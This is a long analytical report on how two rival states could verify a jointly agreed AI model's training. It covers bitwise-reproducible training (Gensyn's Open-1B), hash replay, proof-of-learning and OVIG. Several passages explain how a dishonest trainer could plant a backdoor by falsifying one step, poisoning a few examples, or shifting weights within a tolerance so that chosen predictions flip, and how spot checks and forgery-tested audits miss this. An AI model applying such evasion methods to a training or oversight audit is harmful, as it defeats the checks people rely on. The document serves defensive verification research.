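Adding integers is exact as long as the total fits in the format, so the order doesn't matter and the chip never has to cut off digits. The totals fit here because a GPU handles 16,384 tokens at a time, and even 16,384 of the largest possible products add up to less than 270 million, well below the 32-bit integer limit of about 2.1 billion. Gensyn says it chose 8-bit numbers for speed, but the fast circuits are usable here only because the addition is exact.

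Training with 8-bit numbers caused its own problems. In one trial, the spacing between the 8-bit levels grew until rounding errors swamped the weights, and the first layers became unstable after about 2,000 steps. Another fault, in the 8-bit attention code, produced zero gradients in one place, but its effects showed up only after about 116 billion tokens, more than a quarter of the length of the final run. Gensyn could stop, fix the code and start again. Two states that had already frozen their code and drawn their seed would have to negotiate every fix, so they would probably want to do a full-length rehearsal first.

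### Hashing each step and replaying one

After every step, the program hashes the data the model just processed, the weights, the gradients and the optimizer state (running averages of past gradients that the next update needs). A hash takes up almost no storage. A full checkpoint, which contains the weights and optimizer state, takes up about 16 gigabytes, so saving one after each of the 80,957 steps would require about 1.3 petabytes. Gensyn saved one every 100 steps, about 13 terabytes in total.

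To replay a step, an auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, runs forward to that step and compares the hash with the published one. The replay program supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary x86 and ARM processors. At the speeds Gensyn measured, a typical step would take about 15 minutes on one H100, and the whole run about two and a half years. Gensyn therefore proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps.

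Partial checking is much less useful to a state. If a trainer tampered with one step out of 80,957, checking a random 1% of the steps would miss it 99% of the time. But a state could check every step quickly by rerunning all the 100-step segments at once. With 810 H100s, this would take about a day for most segments and two days for the last few, which use larger batches. If each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended, and the first starts from weights the checker generated from the seed, this check is as strong as retraining from scratch. However, it requires one state to train first and hand over its checkpoints.

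### Finding the step where two runs part

Suppose both states have trained Open-1B, and each has a list of 80,957 hashes. Their starting weights match but their final hashes differ, so at some step the two runs began in the same training state and ended in different ones.

The states can use binary search to find the first step where their runs differ. They start by comparing their hashes for step 40,478. If the hashes match, the runs diverged after that step; otherwise, they diverged at or before it. The states then compare hashes at the middle of the remaining range, and repeat until they find the step. They need at most 17 comparisons, since $2^{17}$ is 131,072, which is more than 80,957.

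The trainers could also swap their lists, which would be only about 2.6 megabytes each. Halving is more useful when hashes take a lot of computation. Arun and colleagues, who credit the halving method to work by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum in 2013, use a variation in which the trainers save a small number of checkpoints, say 20, and find the interval in which they diverged. The trainers rerun only that interval, again saving 20 checkpoints, and repeat until they reach a single step. In total, each trainer reruns less than 6% of the training.

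Verde is for a client who pays several companies to run the same job because the client can't afford to run it alone. If the companies disagree, a referee finds the disputed step and compares their hashes for each operation (such as a matrix multiplication) within it. The referee then computes only the first operation on which they differ, using roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one company is honest.

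Two states can resolve a dispute without a referee and without trusting each other's reports. Both have the code and the data, and their matching hashes show that their runs were identical when the disputed step began. Each can replay the step privately. If a state's replay gives its own original hash, the rival's run went wrong. If it gives the rival's hash, the fault is in the state's own cluster, perhaps a bad chip or an intruder, and the state can correct the step and continue from there.

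A state that suspects someone has tampered with its NVIDIA GPUs can replay the step on different hardware, such as an Apple laptop or an Intel processor. If the rival refuses to admit an error, any third country with the files can run the same test.

### How much of this anyone has tested

Engineering problems interrupted the Open-1B run several times, so Gensyn trained the model in seven segments. After each restart, the program repeated some earlier steps, and Gensyn compared the new hashes with the old ones to validate the restart. This is real evidence of determinism over a month-long run. But every segment ran on the same cluster, so the run provides little evidence about bitwise reproducibility on other hardware.

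*OPEN-1B* doesn't report a second complete run, or how many steps anyone has replayed on other kinds of chip. No outside group appears to have published an audit by early December 2026. According to Gensyn's documentation, more operations on Apple chips exactly match an ordinary processor in recent releases of the related product. This suggests that some operations didn't match before, which is some reason to want an audit. The design of Open-1B looks sound, and anyone can test it, but almost all the evidence so far that it works across different chips comes from the company that built it.

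### What exactness cost

Gensyn measured training speed in tokens per second against ordinary PyTorch, using the same model design and data.

| Cluster | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit (used for Open-1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine (8 GPUs) | 288,000 | 23,600 (12.2 times slower) | 42,100 (6.8 times slower) |
| 6 machines (48 GPUs) | 1,136,000 | 129,100 (8.8 times slower) | 217,500 (5.2 times slower) |

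The gap is narrower on six machines mainly because PyTorch lost more of its speed there. Gensyn's machines communicated over a slow network, and a faster program spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network. On a faster network, the slowdown would probably be closer to the single-machine figures. The 16-bit column is the fairest measure of how much reproducibility slows training, since the other comparison gives RepOps the advantage of smaller numbers.

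These figures exclude hashing, which took about 6 seconds per step regardless of the number of machines. On six machines, that was 21% of the total time, and it cut the speed to 169,400 tokens per second. With hashing, Gensyn's run was about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch, taking 27.8 days of computing instead of about four. Much of the hashing time looks avoidable. Gensyn copied the data from the GPUs to ordinary processors for hashing, but plans to hash it on the GPUs instead. The states could also hash every hundredth step and rerun one interval if their hashes ever differed.

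Combining gradients in a fixed order added less overhead. In a separate test, it took 13% longer than NCCL with two machines, 59% longer with four and 3.5 times as long with six. The method works in pairs, so it needs extra rounds of communication when the number of machines isn't a power of two, as with six.

These slowdowns are much larger than the one in the Verde paper, where RepOps took 67% longer than PyTorch to train a Llama model with a billion weights on an A100. That test used FP32 for both, so PyTorch probably benefited little from the matrix circuits that make 16-bit training fast. The states' slowdown should be closer to the Open-1B figures.

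### What the model can do

Open-1B is a weak model. It scored 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Making the training reproducible probably didn't cause the low score, since OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary open model of similar size, scored only 26.9% after training on ten times as many tokens. The gap between the two models was wider on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, where Open-1B scored 48.6% and OLMo 2 1B scored 67.5%. On trivia questions, Open-1B scored 30.0% and OLMo 2 1B scored 50.1%.

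Gensyn attributes the gap to shorter training, which the slowdown made necessary. The use of 8-bit numbers may also have contributed. Gensyn trained a 16-bit PyTorch version on the same stream of data, and after 400 billion tokens the two versions' losses (the error that training is meant to reduce) were about 0.2 apart. If the 8-bit version was the worse one, as seems very likely, it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average. A state that wanted to avoid this drop could train in 16-bit, at roughly 1.7 times the cost on six machines.

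### What an audit covers

Gensyn says that an audit "does not eliminate biases from the model". The audit shows which data went into the training and that nothing else did. Like matching hashes, it does not protect against documents that someone planted in the data beforehand.

*OPEN-1B* goes further and states that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. That is true only in the weak sense that whatever the model learned must have come from the published data and recipe. The dataset contains 332 million documents, and reading one per minute without a break would take more than 600 years. Even an auditor who knew exactly what the dataset contained would not necessarily know what a model will learn from it.

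Gensyn also has a commercial interest in this approach. It offers a product, REE, that runs finished models reproducibly and issues a receipt that others can check by rerunning the job. In *Introducing REE*, Ortega, Decker and Boneville suggest using it to check model evaluations, paid computing and the settlement of markets, but caution that a receipt "is not a lie detector". The Gensyn Foundation's December 2025 press release, *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, advertises a digital token for a network where people can supply AI computing, with "deterministic verification" among its selling points. This commercial interest is a reason for someone else to test the claim that the bits match on every supported chip. It doesn't make the Open-1B measurements wrong, and Gensyn has little reason to exaggerate how slow its own method is.

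The library may be harder for a state to accept. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, and its REE product includes components that users download under licence without the source code. Neither state could accept a library it can't read, for the same reason that weapons inspectors refuse equipment whose workings they can't examine. Gensyn could show both states the source, or each state could write its own library from a shared specification of every rounding rule and every order of addition. Writing two libraries would be more work, but if both produced the same 80,957 hashes, neither state would have to rely on Gensyn's code or the other's.

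## From Open-1B to a usable verifier: cost, chips and later training stages

Open-1B does little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, so it is too weak to judge a rival's laboratory records. A usable verifier would have to be much larger and go through post-training, and each state would want to do the training on chips it trusts.

### What two matching runs would cost

Gensyn used 48 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. An H100 rented for an implied $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, one run would cost about $94,000 and a matching pair about $189,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a higher median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for mid-October, which would raise the cost of one run to about $113,000.

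DeepSeek-V4 is a capable open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two versions, Flash and Pro. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights per token, and Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion. At six operations per active weight per token, training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for Flash and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for Pro. If H100s did this work at 40% of their peak speed, which Gensyn's PyTorch baseline reached on one machine, the runs would cost about $5 million for Flash and $20 million for Pro.

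This method is rough, but it gives $77 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports published estimates of $60 million to $120 million for models of that class.

Frontier models cost even more to train. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put GPT-4's final training run at $40 million. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier* suggests that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since then, to about $400 million in 2026.

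How much exactness adds to these figures depends mostly on whether the two states use the same kind of chip. If the chips match, the states need only determinism, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put its overhead at 1.6 to 8.2% for a Llama model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. If the chips differ, the best guide is the slowdown Gensyn measured, which ranged from 5.2 to 12.2 times.

| Model | One ordinary run | Two runs, same kind of chip | Two runs, different kinds of chip |
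|---|---|---|---|
| Open-1B | $14,000 | $29,000 | $189,000 (as trained, with hashing) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $5 million | $11 million | $53 to 123 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $20 million | $41 million | $200 to 480 million |
| Frontier model of 2026 | $400 million | $840 million | $4 to 10 billion |

Gensyn's ratios come from a model with 1.6 billion weights and may not hold for one a thousand times larger. The same-chip column may also be too low for big models, whose matrix multiplications are often split across several GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the deterministic settings for combining the pieces reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64 to 89%.

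Two wealthy states could pay any of these sums. Time may be a bigger obstacle, because a run that normally takes three months would take between 15 months and three years on the same number of chips. The table leaves out development costs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. The states could avoid much of the development cost by following published recipes, but they would still need trial runs.

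The two states could avoid nearly all of the cost by starting from someone else's open model and retraining only the last stages. But any backdoor in that model would pass into both copies, and the hashes would still match.

### Replaying a sample of the steps

One state could train the model alone while the other only checks it. Suppose the trainer hands over a hash for each of Open-1B's 80,957 steps, and the other state then picks steps at random to replay. If the trainer falsified 250 of them, the chance that 970 random replays would miss them all is

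$$\left(1-\frac{250}{80{,}957}\right)^{970} \approx 0.05$$

This check would therefore catch the trainer 95% of the time. It would cost roughly $700, at about 15 minutes per step on one H100.

The trainer chooses how many steps to falsify, though. With ten false steps, the other state would need to replay about 21,000 steps for a 95% chance of including at least one false one. With a single false step, it would need to replay about 76,900, which is 95% of the run.

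The trainer may need to falsify only one step to cheat. It could privately fine-tune the model on poisoned examples, record the result as the outcome of an ordinary step, and run every later step honestly. *OPEN-1B* notes that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor. Because further training could remove the backdoor, the trainer would probably plant it late, so the other state should always replay the end of the run. The other state could also look for steps that moved the weights unusually far, but a light fine-tune might move them no further than a normal step does.

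Even the $700 check would cost more than that, because Gensyn saved a full checkpoint only every 100 steps. Reaching 970 scattered steps from the nearest earlier checkpoints would mean rerunning about 42% of the training, unless the trainer kept a checkpoint for every step.

Replaying everything would take roughly two-thirds of the original run's GPU-hours, so it would save only about a third of the money.

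Sampling makes more sense in commerce than between rival states. A company that trains hundreds of models for clients might not accept even a small chance of being caught cheating on each one, while a state that rigs one verifier takes that chance only once.

### Cheaper checks and what they take on trust

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to sample steps without storing all the intermediate states. Software runs alongside the training. After every update, it multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with fewer columns, which gives a small fingerprint of the weights, and adds a hash of that fingerprint to a signed chain of records. It also replays some updates at random while the old weights are still available. A false update that leaves the fingerprint unchanged must alter a great many weights, which makes it easier for a replay to detect. With this software,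 training a model with two billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

The system was built for researchers who want to show that they trained a model as their paper describes, and the checking software runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographically secure way of linking that software to the records. Their fast version instead uses a deliberately scrambled program to sign the records, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it. That seems reasonable for a university laboratory, but a state could have its intelligence service work on breaking the program for as long as it liked. The chance of detection also still depends on the number of false updates, so a single one remains hard to catch.

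Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Applied to a whole training run, existing methods would multiply the work by an estimated 500,000. Their blueprint proves only small pieces:

1. The trainer publishes hashes that commit it to the data, the starting weights and the model's design.
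2. During training, it publishes further hashes of selected intermediate results, while a device on the network records the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps at random. The trainer reruns them and proves that the results fit both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, and that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away. These are design estimates, and the blueprint lists 13 open problems. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, including both versions of DeepSeek-V4.

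The network device is meant to stop a trainer from inventing a consistent set of records for a run that never happened. In the stronger version, the auditor installs its own tap inside the trainer's data centre. In the weaker version, the trainer's network cards sign their own records, so the auditor must trust the cards' firmware and supply chain. A state might refuse to let a rival put a device in its data centre, and it would have little reason to agree in this case. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra work when the trainer wants to hide the data or the model's design, but here the two states chose both together.

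Hardware attestation, in which chips sign a record of what they ran, could be very cheap once suitable chips existed, but it would again require trusting the chipmakers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of vendors own the necessary designs, and they expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for checking or controlling AI development and found that those most needed for treaties, including cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature.

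Ansari argues that such hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, not make it impossible. That standard is sensible for a seal on a container, but evidence of tampering helps attestation only if the inspector can regularly examine the rival's chips, and it doesn't protect against a flaw the manufacturer built in.

### Chips that each state can trust

The United States and China may not be able to get the prices in the cheap column of the cost table. American export controls introduced in October 2022 restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, as Ansari notes, and China might not want its trusted copy of the verifier to depend on American chips anyway.

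American companies design all the GPUs that Gensyn's replay program supports. The program also runs on ARM processors, and Huawei's Kunpeng server processors use the ARM instruction set, so China could probably replay single steps on a processor of its own. But training a large model on such processors would be far too slow.

For that, it would need an accelerator such as Huawei's Ascend. DeepSeek has tested one part of its software, which overlaps computation with communication between chips, on both NVIDIA and Ascend hardware. The software ran 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives on general workloads. That experiment measured speed and didn't test whether the two kinds of chip can produce the same bits. DeepSeek's work on exact matching aimed instead to reproduce the results of hand-written NVIDIA code. It writes many of its GPU routines in TileLang, a language that follows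 the conventions of NVIDIA's compiler so that the results can match bit for bit.

Adding Ascend to a reproducible run would probably take the same kind of work that researchers have done on NVIDIA and AMD chips. Open-1B's integer arithmetic would make this easier because it doesn't depend on how a chip rounds. Gensyn also adds up part of the attention gradient in 64-bit fixed-point numbers (in effect, integers with an implied decimal point). Engineers would need to carefully match the operations that still use floating-point numbers, including normalization and the final weight update, across chips.

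The state with the slower chips would also set the timetable, because neither state can rely on the verifier until both runs finish.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run. It writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The two states therefore have to reproduce every word the model writes.

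A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a random number determines which one it writes. Suppose that "permitted" covers all random numbers up to 0.6000000 on one cluster and up to 0.6000001 on the other. Even if the same seed gives both clusters the number 0.60000005, the first picks another word and the second picks "permitted". The rest of each answer then builds on a different word, so the two answers may earn different scores and push the weights in different directions.

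A changed bit would ruin a match in pretraining too, but there the states can fix the contents of every batch in advance. During generation, nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model finishes it. The software keeps the chips busy by regrouping answers as some finish and others start, and it often adds numbers in a different way when the batch size changes. The bits in one answer can therefore depend on which other answers the chip was processing at the time.

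In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason that models give varying answers even when they always pick the most likely word. As *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts, the lab wrote routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B. The slowdown was about 61.5%. With another project, slime, the lab extended the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

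*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that overhead. The paper first showed how common mismatches are. Changing only the load on SGLang, a popular program for running models, changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When a trainer recomputed the probabilities of words that the model had already generated, between 1.0% and 47.7% of the probabilities exactly matched the originals.

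SGLang and its rival vLLM have deterministic modes, which always use one conservative method for each operation. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of the faster methods also give results that don't depend on the batch, as long as the software doesn't switch between them. Their system, Detent, finds the few settings that trigger a switch and fixes them before the run. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per word as the ordinary software, while the deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. With a fixed seed, models of up to 70 billion weights generated bit-for-bit identical text during reinforcement learning when the batches changed. A whole training step took at most 1.18 times as long as with the ordinary software.

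AI companies have their own reasons to want this, so the states can probably count on further progress without paying for it. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the small mismatch between generation and training made an ordinary reinforcement learning run collapse, while the run with Detent stayed stable.

Detent's guarantee covers only one type of GPU, one version of the software and one way of dividing the model among chips. Cankaya likewise got identical bits only when these and the number format were fixed. Two states with the same chips could adopt a common set-up. With different chips, they would need something like Gensyn's fixed order for both training and generation, but Open-1B covers only pretraining.

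### What DeepSeek-V4 adds

DeepSeek set out to make pretraining, post-training and everyday use of its models match bit for bit. Its engineers replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix library, which can't guarantee the same result for every batch. They also replaced atomic additions with separate totals that the chip adds up in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as minimal. It doesn't report a second run with matching weights, which would be the real test, but it shows a leading Chinese developer building determinism into models with up to 1.6 trillion weights.

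The report also shows that large-scale post-training is prone to interruption, because DeepSeek's scheduler can stop any job to free up chips and hardware often fails. Restarting unfinished answers from scratch would bias the model toward short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek therefore records every token as the model produces it and resumes from the record. Its engineers note that a deterministic system could instead regenerate the same answer from the same seed, but this would take more computing.

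Such records could help two states check each other's generated text. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can check a finished answer in a single pass by computing the probabilities at every position at once. Xin and colleagues found that these recomputed probabilities matched the originals exactly. One state could therefore send its generated text to the other, which would run its own copy of the model and check that the agreed seed picks the same tokens. This should be much faster than generating the text again. Unlike the writer of a rounding log, the sender would have no choices to exploit, because the weights and the seed determine every token.

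DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. A model also grades the tasks that simple rules can't score. Two states that copied this recipe would have to match every specialist and every grade. If the model used tools during training, they would also have to match the tools' results, which could differ if a program finished in time on one cluster but timed out on the other.

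A verifier could do without most of this. The states could fine-tune it on a fixed set of examples, such as old laboratory records with agreed verdicts, and that stage would be as repeatable as pretraining. The verifier would lack some of the reasoning ability that reinforcement learning provides, which could matter a lot when evidence of a weapons programme is scattered across several million pages.

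## Accepting weights that nearly match: proof-of-learning and its successors

If the two states use different chips, producing identical bits would make training much slower, since exact arithmetic made Gensyn's training 5 to 12 times slower. Both states could instead train at full speed on whatever chips they have and accept the result if the two sets of weights are close enough. The tolerance is the largest difference they would accept.

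If the weights only nearly match, the two states hold different files with different hashes. The inspection machine runs only one, so one state has to accept the file its rival trained. Whether that is safe depends on how much the rival could hide within the tolerance.

### Measuring how far apart two models are

The usual test treats each set of weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and measures the straight-line distance between the two points:

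$$\lVert W_A - W_B \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j \left(W_{A,j} - W_{B,j}\right)^2} < \delta$$

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) explains how to choose the threshold $\delta$. The model is trained honestly on several kinds of chip, then retrained with different random choices, such as another order of the data, and the distances between the resulting models are recorded. The threshold has to be larger than the distances caused by different chips and much smaller than those caused by different random choices. In the rounding-log experiments, models trained on different GPUs ended up 1.1 apart and models trained with different data orders ended up 133 apart, so a threshold of 2 or 3 would meet both conditions.

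A single distance gives little information about where two models' weights differ. If a distance of 1.1 were spread evenly over the 23 million weights in that experiment, each weight would differ by about 0.0002. The test would also accept a model in which one weight differed by 1.1 and the rest matched exactly.

Rounding differences also grow during a run, so a check on the final weights needs a loose threshold. Most schemes therefore have an auditor replay shorter stretches, from one saved checkpoint to the next. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, divided the distance by the average amount that the two versions had moved:

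$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)} < \delta$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the trainer's checkpoints and $\hat W_i$ is the result of the replay. If the original run and the replay each moved the weights about 10 units and ended 0.5 apart, the ratio is about 0.05.

Each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so the comparison excludes any earlier difference. A trainer who shifts the weights slightly between each checkpoint and the next could therefore pass every check and still end with weights far from those of an honest run.

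The threshold must be loose enough to accept honest work and tight enough to reject false work. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that there is a smallest threshold for any required rate of accepting honest steps and a largest one for any permitted rate of accepting false steps. If the largest is below the smallest, no threshold can meet both requirements. The proof doesn't show how to find these thresholds, which would take a precise model of how rounding noise varies with the chip, the software and the current weights. Fang and colleagues say no such model exists.

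### Proof-of-learning and the forgeries that passed it

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to let the owner of a stolen model prove ownership, and to let a company that distributes training among outside workers check their work. The trainer's log contains the checkpoints, a list of the examples used in each step, and hashes of those examples. The auditor replays only the few largest updates from each pass through the data, on the theory that forged logs contain unusually large ones.

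As a rule of thumb, Jia and colleagues suggested setting $\delta$ to the average size of a few training updates. This is loose enough for a trainer to hide a change as big as an ordinary training step in every stretch. But they argued that forging a log for somebody else's model would take at least as much computing as training it, so a thief would gain nothing.

A group led by Rui Zhang soon refuted that argument by producing false logs that passed and took less computing than honest training. Fang and colleagues found that these forgeries depended on loose settings, with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance that let the model be 10% different. On one image dataset, the forgeries failed when both numbers were ten times smaller. Fang's group then produced forgeries of their own, which passed under a range of settings and took a fraction of the computing that the earlier ones had.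 They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version of proof-of-learning without a better theory of how neural networks train.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a repair that stopped every published attack, including their own. It scales the threshold to the update, so the distance between the trainer's update and the replayed one must be less than the length of the shorter one. Two updates can pass this test while pointing almost 60 degrees apart, so the repair still leaves room for cheating.

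Making forgery take more compute than training would deter a thief, but not a state that wanted a backdoor in the verifier and was willing to spend several training runs' worth of compute to get it. Choi and colleagues recognised this and set out to catch any cheat that is computationally feasible, however much compute it takes. They relied on the fact that a model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. By measuring this on 1% of the examples, an auditor can tell whether a checkpoint followed from the data listed for it, using about 1.3% of the compute that training took. In experiments with GPT-2, the test detected skipped data and logs spliced together from two runs.

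It can't expose extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which examples to test. Large additions show up as unusually big movements of the weights. But a rival would be most likely to try a modest addition in a few places or small changes to the weights, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that both would escape detection. They say the small weight changes could be used to insert backdoors.

Proof-of-learning may still be useful for other treaty problems. Baker and colleagues include it in one of six layers of checks on large-scale AI development. In that layer, trusted chips would replay some of a state's declared work, and power meters would help check the declared total. The aim is to catch undeclared uses of thousands of chips, and hiding a backdoor takes far less computing than that.

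### Checking every step on identical chips

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, a check designed specifically to detect backdoors. After each step, the trainer reports its new weights and the batch of data it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the model's last layers, starting with the one that turns the model's internal numbers into scores for each possible next word. The auditor rejects the step if the distance between its version of those layers and the trainer's exceeds a threshold, which comes from a quantile of the distances between honest runs.

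Checking only the last layers makes verification up to three times as fast as training. This works for a single step because the earlier layers haven't changed yet. Detection got worse when the auditor let several steps pass between checks.

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. When 10% of a batch was poisoned, a trigger made the models refuse legitimate requests in 16 to 56% of tests, depending on the model. At that level, checking only the final layer showed a clear difference in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the final layer showed a clear difference only at 50% poisoning, but checking a few more layers also revealed the 10% attack. The results are given as ratios between the distances for dishonest and honest trainers, with no false-alarm rate, so it's hard to say how the test would perform over tens of thousands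 of steps. A patient attacker would also poison less than 10% of a batch.

The scheme assumes that the trainer and the auditor have identical hardware, which rules out two states with different chips. Two states with the same chips have little use for a tolerance for small differences in the weights, because deterministic settings would let them demand an exact match and added only a few percent of overhead in the tests described earlier.

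### Comparing gradients across ten kinds of GPU

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) deals directly with different chips. In its setting, a customer pays a company to fine-tune a model. The company publishes hashes that commit it to its checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches of the run a committee will replay. After replaying each stretch, the committee computes two gradients on the same examples, one at the weights it reached and one at the weights the company reached. If the two sets of weights are nearly the same, the gradients should be too.

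OVIG sorts the differences between the gradients by size and sets a limit at each of 23 percentiles, up to the largest difference, rather than reducing the comparison to one distance. A big change to a few weights therefore stands out even if the others agree. Su and colleagues measured the limits from honest runs on nine NVIDIA GPUs and one from AMD, then tripled them for safety.

Under the original limits, up to 0.43% of honest steps failed in the worst of seven set-ups. A company could tolerate that in a spot check, but a state that checked all 80,957 steps of a run like Open-1B could get about 350 false alarms, each of which might look like an accusation of cheating. With the tripled limits, no honest stretch failed when limits measured on one of three GPUs were applied to another. The highest failure rate was 1.1%, when the limits came from a different dataset. However, tripling the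 limits also gives a cheat three times as much room.

Even with the tripled limits, OVIG detected every instance of crude cheating that Su and colleagues tried. They dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, trained at lower precision and altered the input data. The gradient differences averaged from about 700 to more than 2 million times the limits. Replaying 5% of the run added 14.3% to the computation, and the researchers estimate that the method needs about a thousandth of the storage of a rounding log.

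The trust assumptions are harder to carry over to a treaty:

- Most of the committee must be honest. Two states with one vote each have no honest majority if one of them cheats, and adding neutral countries brings back the third parties that retraining was meant to avoid.
- The trainer must care about money. OVIG deters cheating by making the trainer put down a deposit, about $493 in one worked example. No plausible deposit would deter a state that wanted to rig a weapons inspection.
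- Whoever sets the limits must be honest, because the limits determine how much a cheat can get away with. The inspector could measure them itself, but only if it could obtain the host's chips. Otherwise it would have to take the host's word for how noisy those chips are.

The states would not need the committee or the deposit if each replayed the other's entire run. Each would have to do roughly another training run's worth of computation, and they would still have to agree on the limits.

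### The room that a tolerance leaves

Suppose that the states train a model the size of Open-1B on different chips, and agree to accept the result if no weight differs by more than one step, meaning the smallest change that its number format allows. That sounds strict. But a dishonest state could then move each of the 1.61 billion weights up one step, down one step or not at all, which gives it three options per weight:

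$$1.61 \times 10^9 \times \log_2 3 \approx 2.55 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 319 \text{ megabytes}$$

This is about a tenth of the model's size in a 16-bit format. Whoever wrote the rounding log had about two million yes-or-no choices over a whole run, which amount to a quarter of a megabyte of data.

A state with 319 megabytes of free choice does not necessarily have a backdoor. The figure measures how many models the state could reach, but all of them lie very close to the honest one, and none may behave differently in any way that matters. For example, the state could store a 319-megabyte file in the last digits of the weights, but the file would do nothing, because the agreed code only uses the weights for arithmetic.

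Deliberate changes, though, may be harmful even if rounding errors of the same size are not. Rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel, while an attacker can choose changes that all push an output the same way. If every weight has the same small influence on that output, $n$ random changes add up to about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of one, while $n$ chosen changes add up to $n$ times. For 1.61 billion weights, the chosen changes would have about 40,000 times the effect of the random ones. The number format also matters, because one rounding step is about a ten-millionth of a weight's value in FP32 but can be nearly 1% of it in BF16.

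Su and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment. For each of three models, they took the 100 correct predictions with the narrowest margins and let a dishonest trainer push them towards the wrong answers for 100 steps, as hard as it could without failing a given check. The table shows how many predictions flipped under a proof-of-learning-style limit on weight distance and under OVIG's limits.

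| Steps between checks | Weight distance: Qwen3-4B | Weight distance: BERT-large | Weight distance: ResNet-152 | OVIG: all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

So a tolerance calibrated on honest runs can let a dishonest trainer control chosen outputs, at least when the auditor checks only a single distance. This was true for ResNet-152, an image classifier, even when the auditor replayed every step.

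OVIG's limits held up much better. With a check at every step, the typical Qwen3-4B prediction moved only about one part in 70,000 of the way to flipping after 100 steps. If the pushes added up at that rate, a million steps would move it about 14% of the way. Real pushes might fade as training continued or might reinforce one another, and a cleverer attack might move the prediction further within the same limits.

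None of this work tests the one-step rule itself. The experiment flipped predictions that were already close to flipping, which is easier than planting a trigger that reverses a confident verdict. OVIG's limits apply to gradients, not to individual weights. A one-step tolerance in FP32 would probably be very hard to exploit, but that is a guess, and a state relying on the verdict of a weapons inspection would want stronger evidence. The same tolerance in BF16 would give a cheat far more room to alter the weights.

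### Comparing what two models do

The states care about the verifier's verdicts rather than its weights, so they might compare behaviour directly. Average scores can miss targeted changes. In another of Su and colleagues' experiments, the trainer changed all ten predictions it targeted in each of two models, ResNet and Qwen. ResNet's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and Qwen's rose slightly. Even when a finer test compared the suspect Qwen model's behaviour with that of six honestly trained copies, 64% of the attacks succeeded.

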